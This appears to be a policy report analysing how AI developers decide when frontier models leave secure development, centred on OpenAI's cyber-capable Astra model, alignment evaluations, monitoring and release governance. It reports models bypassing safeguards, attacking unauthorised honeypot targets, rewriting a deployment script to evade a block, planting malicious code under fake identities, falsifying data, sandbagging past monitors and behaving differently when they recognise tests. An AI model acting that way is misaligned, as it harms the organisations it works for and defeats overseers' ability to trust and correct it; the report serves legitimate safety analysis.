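On August 7, during this work, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. It paused every internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements.

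The framework's stricter rule applies to a model that "reaches" Critical. On August 7, OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra because it could not show that the model was below that threshold, though it did not claim that Astra had reached it. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that it believed Astra met the threshold. If it had waited until then to act, Astra would have spent another 25 days in development under the looser controls.

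The requirements were mostly that certain safeguards be in place. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encryption and other protection for the weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back default permissions for staff and systems, and invested in using its own models to attack the boundaries continuously. The strictest level covered all cyber-related work and any workload involving Astra or specialized cyber models.

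Until the summer, OpenAI focused its monitoring on models that staff were using and on its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all other runs in which a model used tools. The July incident began in an evaluation. The new monitoring rule covered all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From August 7, it also covered every use of Astra with tools.

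By August 18, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the bar, while a significant number of workloads were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, which is sensible because that work produces some of the evidence that later decisions depend on. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", which is some evidence that it enforced the bar.

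Outsiders learned about the finding quickly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. The official did not mention any approval that OpenAI needed. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company would also introduce alignment and security safeguards earlier in development.

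### Restart and release

OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run on August 28, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. The large run was for more capable future versions of Astra, so restarting it was a separate decision from launching the model OpenAI had already built, which happened a few days later.

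OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability. Release required safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, both from misuse and from the model acting on its own. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers to block harmful answers, and limited who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. To address the risk of the model acting on its own, OpenAI extended a version of its internal monitoring system to customers.

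That last safeguard, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation, did not cover all customers equally. Some requests through OpenAI's API carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can examine them and raise an alert but cannot link them or pause the conversation automatically. The monitor does not run at all on one older interface, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there.

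OpenAI also had to weigh a weaker safeguard against better behaviour results. It found that monitors could learn less from Astra's written reasoning than from its predecessor's, but it went ahead because Astra did better on alignment evaluations. This trade is awkward because monitoring exists partly to catch cases where those evaluations are wrong. OpenAI promises in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. This would be a useful exit criterion for later models if OpenAI stated the limit.

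OpenAI released the model in steps. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber abilities at first, and wider access for defenders was planned for later. A few days is little time to learn from restricted use, but the slower schedule for the cyber abilities, which were the reason for the Critical rating, allows more.

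Approving a model does not approve every later use of it. A model with a long memory and standing permissions poses different risks from the same model in a chat window. On September 29 OpenAI launched dots, agents that run on Astra around the clock, each with its own cloud computer and browser. Before the launch, OpenAI ran new tests of how the model behaves over long periods, on tasks whose scope or permissions change partway through. It then wrote another internal report on safeguards and made a separate decision to launch.

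### Two gates before staff use

The system card for Astra describes two new steps between the secure environment and ordinary use by OpenAI's employees. OpenAI instituted "blocking alignment evaluations", and it added an initial period of restricted deployment before making Astra models more broadly available to staff as coding agents.

An evaluation is blocking if the model cannot move on until it has passed. Many tests in a system card are only informative, and staff publish the scores and launch regardless. A blocking test can still miss bad behavior that appears only in real work. Fewer people have the model during the restricted period that follows, so this behavior should do less damage before someone notices it. OpenAI says its experience with Astra inside the company also shaped the safeguards for customers, including the external monitor.

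The two gates seem well matched, but OpenAI has published little about how they operate. The card omits the pass mark for the blocking evaluations, the length of the restricted period, how many people had the model during that time, and what they had to observe before access widened. The order is also slightly unclear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places the evaluations "before internal use", while the longer description in the card places both gates before "broader internal availability". Most likely, the tests came before anyone used Astra for ordinary work, and the restricted period came between the first users' access and everyone else's.

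The pass mark matters because most of the behaviour results in the card are comparisons. In the test closest to internal use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as a signal about the risk of internal deployment, though it does not identify the test as one of the blocking evaluations. Improvement on the previous model would be a weak condition for passing a gate, because the previous model may have set a poor standard. Half as many incidents also may not mean half the risk, since a more capable model can do more harm each time it misbehaves.

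The wording also limits the gates to Astra's use as a coding agent. OpenAI's monitoring and security rules cover training and evaluation, where the July incident began, but a blocking alignment test cannot come before all of that work, because some of it has to happen before there is a model to test.

### Which body decided

The card names a decision-maker for Astra only in the case of the public launch. The Safety Advisory Group recommended finding the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI leadership then determined that they were, both informed by an internal report on the safeguards. The card and OpenAI's posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1 use only "we" for whoever was responsible for the pauses, the finding about Critical capability, the restart and the gates before staff use.

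| Step in 2026 | Kind of condition | Who decided, in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and its end | Safeguards in place | "We" |
| August 6–7: cannot rule out Critical in Astra | Capability result | "We" |
| Each paused Astra workload resumes | Safeguards in place | "We" |
| August 28: large run restarts | Safeguards in place, with evidence of good behaviour | "We" |
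| Astra opens to staff as a coding agent | Behaviour result, then restricted use | "We" |
| September 1: Astra meets Critical | Capability result | "We" |
| September 3: Astra launches | Safeguards in place | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership determines |
| September 22: GPT-6 Sol and Luna fall below Critical in cybersecurity | Capability result | Safety Advisory Group finds enough evidence to recommend this |
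| September 22: GPT-6 Sol and Luna launch | Safeguards in place | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership determines |
| September 29: dots launch | Safeguards in place | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership determines |

This pattern may have an innocent explanation. Companies write "we" in public posts as a matter of style, and OpenAI's framework gives the Safety Advisory Group a part in judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the group may well have met on the night of August 6. The appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna slightly supports this reading, because OpenAI credits the group there with a judgment about capability.

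The pattern also has a more worrying possible explanation. OpenAI names the advisers and leadership where it mentions a written Safeguards Report, and it mentions these reports in connection with public launches. If no similar report is written before a training run restarts or staff get access to a model, research and security managers may be making those decisions without a formal recommendation. The decision to restart the largest run matters at least as much as the decision to launch a finished model, because it determines how capable the next model will be. The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

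### Safety cases for training

On September 28, less than four weeks after the launch, OpenAI proposed a broader condition in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argues that written safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on such arguments.

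The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate a training run, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. Including investigations is a good idea because, after July, an argument that a training environment is safe would be hard to believe if it did not explain what went wrong in the previous environment and why it would not happen again.

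Requiring a safety case before a training run could continue would close the timing gap in the Critical rule, which applies only after a finding about a model's abilities. The case would have to address the model that the run might produce. A lack of evidence would then stop the run, whereas a rule that stops training only when someone finds a problem lets it continue.

OpenAI presents safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because unexpected behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. The doubt is reasonable, since aircraft engineers can usually rely on long experience of how metal fails, while no one has comparable experience of a model that does not exist yet. But when OpenAI says safety cases "should be required", it is describing a rule it would like to see, and at the time it was still working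 on a framework to formalise these practices. Even under such a rule, a developer could honestly admit large uncertainties in a safety case, and someone would still have to decide whether they were too large, so the requirement's value would depend on who had the authority to reject the case.

### Three stages in November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides the company's work into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI aims to contain models in sandboxed environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it protects against misuse and misalignment at scale.

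The developer must answer a different question at each gate. While a model is in research, the developer needs to know whether the secure environment can contain it. Before staff get the model, the developer needs to know how it behaves with fewer restrictions, and before customers get it, how it responds to strangers who may want to cause harm. A good answer at one gate is of limited use at the next. If a model stayed in its sandbox for months because the sandbox was strong, the developer would learn little about whether to trust it with an employee's permissions.

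*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI trains models in an environment with no internet connection, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. The article also says that, for research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

This is stricter than what OpenAI described in August, when it was adding controls to isolate higher-risk workloads from the internet and expected staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alarm within half an hour. The 35 seconds is how long the automatic stop takes to work, while the half hour is how long staff have to decide. An automatic stop removes the human delay in the clearest case, where a model that should be offline is online. It helps less when a model misuses a connection it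 is supposed to have, as models used by staff normally do.

### Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview

Several months before the events at OpenAI, Anthropic required a one-day review of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before staff could use it. A bad result could presumably have delayed access or limited it to fewer people, so the review gave Anthropic a chance to refuse while that was still easy to do.

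One day is very little time to judge a model's behaviour. Tests can catch a model that misbehaves often or in situations the testers have thought of. But a day of tests may miss behaviour that appears only a few dozen times in weeks of use by a whole company, like the significant incidents that Anthropic later counted in staff use of early versions.

This is a strong argument for OpenAI's second gate. If a short review cannot find rare failures, a period with few users and narrow permissions can limit the harm they cause. A longer review would help only up to a point, because the failures arose during real tasks on real infrastructure, which testers would struggle to imitate.

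Anthropic's decision about the general release of Mythos Preview depended on a capability result, the model's skill at finding software flaws. The model's good behaviour in tests did not resolve this concern, because a model that does what its user wants will also do what an attacker wants unless something else prevents it.

Anthropic made this class of ability available to the public in June, with Claude Fable 5, once it had classifiers in place as a safeguard. OpenAI followed much the same logic with Astra in September, but it could point to a published threshold that Astra had crossed and a rule about what followed from crossing it. Anthropic's current policy relies more on its officers' judgment of the overall risk. This lets them respond to a danger that no threshold describes, but it also gives critics less to hold them to.

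### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards before a "high-risk internal deployment" for misalignment and AI research, but not for misuse. In this report's terms, a capability result triggers the condition and a safeguard satisfies it. The framework does not set a minimum period of restricted use.

Such a rule might not have covered the events of July. OpenAI's models acted outside their instructions, so the harm would count as misalignment and fall under the stricter branch. But this happened during an evaluation in a sandbox, and it is a matter of interpretation whether that is a deployment at all, let alone a high-risk one. Someone who classed it as ordinary testing would have had no safeguards to approve. OpenAI's framework had the same weakness, because its rule on misalignment safeguards for High cyber models concerned large-scale internal deployment.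 Both companies set conditions for letting staff use a model but paid less attention to what the model could reach during the tests that come first.

Meta's 2025 framework is blunter. It limits who may use a high-risk model and stops development of a critical one, so a capability result is enough to keep a model in the secure environment, regardless of its behaviour test results. This is easier to apply than a judgment about whether safeguards are sufficient, and it leaves less room for argument. However, people outside the core team cannot find the problems that only wider use reveals, and the approach depends on Meta rating the model correctly.

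## What counts as evidence that a model is fit to leave

A condition such as "safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk" does not specify how much evidence is enough. That depends on the standard of proof (how convincing the evidence must be) and the burden of proof (which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive). The evidence on a new model is nearly always inconclusive in some respect, so the outcome often depends on who bears the burden.

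A developer gathers most of the evidence about its own models. Within the company, the burden of proof can fall on the people who want a model to leave secure development or on those who want to keep it there.

| Standard | What someone must show | Who bears the burden | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling a capability out | The model lacks a dangerous ability | Those who want to keep lighter protections | They have failed to rule it out |
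| Failing to rule it out | A reasonable doubt remains | Nobody has to prove that the ability exists | Stronger protections apply |
| Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk | The remaining risk is acceptable | Those who want to deploy the model | Advisers can ask for more tests, and leadership decides |
| Risk report | The overall risk is acceptable | The experts who draft the report | The doubt goes into the overall estimate, and senior officers judge it |
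| Safety case | A complete argument that the system is safe for a stated use | Those who want to proceed | The work stops |

OpenAI's written rule on Critical models does not quite match any of these. It applies to a model that "reaches" the threshold, so whoever believes the model is that dangerous has to show it, and the looser controls stay in place if the evidence is mixed. OpenAI in effect reversed this burden of proof for Astra in August, when it tightened controls because it could not rule the capability out. Anthropic's policy before late February 2026 also reversed the burden, by requiring staff to argue that a model was still far from a dangerous threshold.

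The "sufficiently minimize" standard formally puts the burden of proof on those who want to deploy. But it sets no numerical threshold, so two careful people could read the same safeguards report and differ on whether it met the standard, with no agreed way to settle the disagreement.

A risk report is looser still, because a strong result in one area can make up for a weak one in another. Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment rose from very low to low with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the company still launched them. That may have been reasonable, since a low risk can be worth taking. But unless a company decides beforehand what level of risk is too high, its estimate can keep rising without changing its decisions.

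### Proving an ability and proving its absence

One good demonstration can prove that a model has an ability. OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account. With these results, the Critical rating no longer depended on where the pass mark was set.

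It is much harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A low score may instead mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or instructions, or that it refused to try. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain how they checked for refusals that hide an ability and for reward hacking, in which a model earns credit through a shortcut. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answers or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of greatly underestimating the model's abilities was low.

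It also helps to know which results could have changed a decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations the company used to assess each capability threshold from "additional informational assessments", so an outsider can at least see which tests OpenAI relied on.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

A test can rule out a capability only while models still fail it. By February 2026 Anthropic was running out of such tests for AI research. Its AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

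On February 10, Anthropic published its determination that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. The company acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The system card for Opus 4.6 reports that the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so they no longer helped to rule out the threshold. Anthropic based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that better tools and software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

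The 16 employees worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and they were partly making a forecast, though people who work with a model every day may well know more about its weaknesses than any benchmark score could show. The wording of the threshold also set a high bar, because a model that did nine-tenths of a junior researcher's work would not "fully automate" the job, even though it could greatly change the pace of research.

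Anthropic did not rely on this judgement alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 with the February statement. The company did part of what crossing the threshold would have required, while maintaining that the model had not crossed it. This seems a good way to handle an unreliable yes-or-no judgement, because less depends on getting it right.

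The AI research threshold in Anthropic's rewritten policy refers to AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In April the company clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve, not doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. A test of a single model cannot measure that rate directly. Anthropic would have to estimate it from trends, perhaps after the model had already been speeding up research for some time.

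### What OpenAI tested on Astra

OpenAI had settled the question of Astra's cyber ability before launch. Much of the remaining argument for releasing it therefore concerned its behaviour. The most striking evidence came from a honeypot test, which gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave and records whether it does.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built the test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark at the centre of the incident. In each task, the model must break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in the infrastructure surrounding the test, which the model had no permission to attack. Reaching that flag took real hacking, but was easier than the assigned task. A well-behaved model should leave the second flag alone however often its legitimate attempts fail.

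Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get the planted flags in 56% of runs, according to OpenAI's September 1 announcement. The system card gives 55.4% at the highest reasoning effort. Astra never tried to get the flags, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. This makes the result more impressive than if the tasks had been easy.

Two other tests measured how the models respond when they are blocked. In one, a second AI system that reviews risky commands has just rejected one of the model's requests. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the model runs into a barrier such as an access-denied error. OpenAI found that Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, but 19% is still a lot for a model with access to a company's systems.

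### The simulation on internal coding tasks

The honeypot is an artificial situation. OpenAI came closer to ordinary work by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed and had both Sol and Astra produce the next turn. Another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

At level 3, a model does something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. At level 4, the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI counted 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). Neither model had a level 4 flag. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user asked it to make emergency changes and deploy them from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked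 the deployment, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to allow an exception.

A gap of 34 to 73 is too large to plausibly be chance. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the original session from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But each model produced only one turn per task, so the method would probably miss trouble that builds up over a long session, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model. Astra also did worse than Sol in one category, searching for credentials.

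Another weakness of the measurement is that OpenAI identified misbehaviour by using a monitor to check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than Sol's, so some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This probably doesn't explain most of the drop, since OpenAI also found that highly destructive behaviour tends to be visible from the model's actions alone.

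### The September 9 corrections and the outside tests

Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the card to clarify how readers should interpret the results. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, signs that the model recognised tests, and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI also noted that the honeypot test covers two planted services during unusually difficult tasks, so it provides limited evidence about anything else.

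OpenAI also clarified that it built the two obstacle tests after Astra had finished training. It had not created training environments to target the honeypot test, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. This makes the results more credible, because a model that had practised on the test could pass without having learned anything broader. Anyone who read the card on September 3, however, would have seen a less cautious account, even though the same limits applied then.

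The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a much worse result in a similar situation. It simulated difficult hacking tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs. It sometimes tried to slip malicious code into simulated open-source projects, in some cases using fake identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs. That drop is somewhat reassuring for a developer, but models often work under instructions that are less clear.

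Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra over three days. In a simulated research task where a model could falsify data, Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. The testing period was short, and at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples.

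Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Good results on the released version are therefore weak evidence that earlier versions were fit to leave the secure environment.

### When a model can tell that it is in a test

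OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In 2025, the company worked with Apollo to train its o3 and o4-mini models not to secretly pursue unintended goals. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also showed that the models behaved better when they recognised a test, so some of the improvement may not have carried over to real use.

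Researchers can partly check for this by interfering with a model's internal activity. Anthropic did so with Opus 4.6, according to a passage of the system card that Ivanov quotes on an online forum. When Anthropic suppressed one internal pattern associated with recognising tests, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, to a rate above that of Claude Opus 4.5 without interference but below that of Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that the original clean result made Opus 4.6 look somewhat better behaved than it was, but still had some value as evidence.

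A newer Anthropic model seems to react more strongly to being told that it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot environment, where it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These were quick experiments in a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

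Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar decisions during real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it correctly what the evaluation measured improved its score substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered the score. Some models probably do badly because they think the test measures skill, so finding a way around an obstacle looks like the right answer.

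The two findings conflict less than they first appear to. With the added line, peralice told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured behaviour, which revealed part of the test's purpose as well as its existence. What a model believes the testers want may matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. This makes awareness difficult to correct for, because a developer would need to know what the model had guessed in each run.

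OpenAI looks in the chain of thought for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. It suggests that an evaluation in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored can be treated like a contaminated one, which the model saw in training. In the simulation of coding tasks, Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and its predecessor, Sol, in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, which is reassuring. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and Astra controls what it writes much better than Sol does. When given instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

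### Deliberately poor performance

A model that recognises a test might also hide what it can do, which is called sandbagging. A low score would then be poor evidence that the model lacks a capability. Sandbagging could also make a model look unable to get around safeguards that it could defeat.

OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform strategically, could do so undetected, even by monitors designed to look for this. OpenAI would therefore probably miss covert underperformance by a model like this. Its evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade detection, which is very different from a model deciding to do so by itself. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that need a lot of written reasoning should be harder to sabotage unnoticed.

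Sandbagging matters a great deal for any finding that a model is below a threshold, but less for Astra's Critical rating, because a model cannot fake a working attack that it is unable to build. A developer that cannot detect sandbagging has a reason to require other evidence for a below-threshold finding, such as the scores of closely related models or an attempt to reveal hidden abilities through training.

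OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) groups the company's methods into three approaches: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which tries to provoke failures that other methods miss. It treats a model's awareness of being tested as a problem for the fixed tests in particular. Combining the approaches makes sense because monitoring can reveal dangers that no fixed test covers, though only after the model has acted. OpenAI has also let outsiders examine its tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the research organisation's six-week review of how well the company's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

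### How many clean runs are enough

Even if a model could never recognise a test, it would take a very large number of runs to rule out rare failures. Suppose that a model fails each run with the same unknown probability p, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

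Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than this, testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. They cannot conclude that the rate is 95% likely to be lower, because that would also depend on how likely they thought different rates were before the test.

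With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If customers then give the model 100,000 tasks a day, the result is compatible with up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number might be far smaller, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean runs. A model that failed at that rate would still fail about once every ten days under the same workload.

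OpenAI saw no level 4 flags in 54,218 simulated tasks with Astra. By the same arithmetic, the upper bound on the rate is about one in 18,000 tasks, or between five and six cases a day at 100,000 tasks a day. Apollo's result shows that a smaller test could easily have missed a real problem. If Astra's true rate of falsifying data in Apollo's setting was 17 in 10,000, a test of 300 runs would have found no cases about 60% of the time.

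### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the failure rate in tests is the same as the rate in real use. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of the runs, only 150 of the 300 clean runs show how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real, so the bound doubles to 2%. If it recognises every run, the test puts no limit on the failure rate in real use, however many runs there are. A developer also cannot safely correct the bound using the share of runs in which the model mentions a test, because that share may understate how often the model recognises one, and Hsu and Arnesen found that recognising a test can also make a model behave worse.

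It is also doubtful that repeated test runs are independent. If a model tends to react to a given situation in the same way, 300 repetitions may provide little more evidence than one. In the AISI results, changing how the instructions described internet access moved the rate from 12% to 0.4%. Ten thousand runs with either version would have measured the rate for that version precisely but given a misleading idea of the rate for the other. A developer usually learns more by varying the situations than by repeating one.

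The formula also assumes that the graders notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles again. Fable 5.2 misdescribed its own solutions in runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, and its explanations were so convincing that peralice at first thought the grader was wrong and saw the misdescriptions only after looking more closely.

Finally, the developer has to run the test once, on a model it has already chosen. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objects to developers running the same tests on many snapshots during training and using the results to guide that training until enough of them pass. The released model is then guaranteed to pass, so passing is no longer good evidence of alignment. Testing many snapshots can also produce a pass by chance. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure.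 If a developer tests 20 such snapshots independently, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 63%. Tests that the developer builds after training avoid this problem the first time, but not once it trains the next model with the results in mind.

Three million runs is a lot for a test team, but a model that handles 100,000 tasks a day completes that many in a month. Strong statistical evidence about rare failures may therefore become available only after a model has left the secure environment, when the failures happen in real use and the developer depends on its monitors to catch them.

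## Who can stop a release, and who can overrule them

The evidence on a new model rarely settles every doubt, so someone at a developer will eventually want to hold back a model that colleagues want to release. Whether they succeed depends largely on which of four powers they have.

Someone who can only advise against a release may object, but the decider can go ahead anyway. Someone whose approval is required has more power, because the model cannot leave secure development until they give it. If someone holds a veto, the release goes ahead unless they object, and the people who want to proceed cannot override that objection. Someone with the power to reverse a decision can act after somebody else has made it, which can mean withdrawing a model that is already released.

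These powers also differ in how much they depend on the holder learning about a release in time. A company has to ask for a required approval, so the approver will normally hear about the model. Someone with a veto has to find out before the release to use it, and a board that can only reverse decisions may find out too late to undo the release, especially if the company has already published the weights.

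### What OpenAI changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made the CEO or a designee the default decision-maker and let the board reverse their decisions or order a different course. It came out a month after the board had fired the CEO, Sam Altman, and then taken him back. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) described the board's authority as a power to hold back a model that leadership had deemed safe.

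The board can still reverse leadership's decisions under the 2025 version, because an appendix repeats the 2023 sentence almost word for word. Readers could miss this because OpenAI writes in the introduction only that the board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight" of those decisions.

OpenAI did end the board's guaranteed access to some of the information that would help it use the power. In 2023, the board was supposed to receive, without asking, a monthly report on risks, a copy of each case that the Safety Advisory Group sent to leadership, and other relevant documents. Leadership was also supposed to consult the board when it appointed the group's members. The 2025 rules drop these provisions. The committee can still demand reports, but this mainly helps directors who already know there is something to ask about.

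The Safety Advisory Group remained purely advisory. In both versions, OpenAI rules out any ability to "filibuster".

### The terms with Delaware and California

The Safety and Security Committee also began as an advisory body. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. By early 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described the committee as having authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

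The committee's current powers come from agreements made in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The nonprofit kept control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan because they supervise charities, and each set conditions for not objecting.

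Both sets of terms keep the committee within the nonprofit and let it require safety measures, up to halting a release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) specifies that the committee can do this "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee could therefore halt the release of a model that meets every exit criterion in OpenAI's framework. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

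The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also provides for a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the contract works as described, the committee can withhold an approval that OpenAI needs, as well as halt a release. The memorandum describes this right as consistent with existing practice, which suggests that the committee was already approving some decisions before the restructuring.

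How much the right covers is unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. This matters most when a model moves from the secure environment to staff use. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", so its approval right might extend to internal deployment, but its explicit power is to halt releases. If the right covers only launches, the committee could keep a model from customers but could not stop OpenAI's staff from using it for months beforehand.

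The nonprofit's board could presumably narrow the committee's authority, which comes from a written consent the board adopted in September 2024. Nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. However, the nonprofit would have to notify California before making a material change, and a dispute over the agreement would go to a court in San Francisco.

The committee also has limited capacity. In an interview with Fortune (2025), its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, described a remit that runs from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. The committee had four members at the time. They serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The OpenAI Foundation says it has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with experience of testing models for the US government.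 His appointment should help the committee judge technical evidence, but it still needs someone to gather that evidence.

### Whether Anthropic's Trust can stop a release

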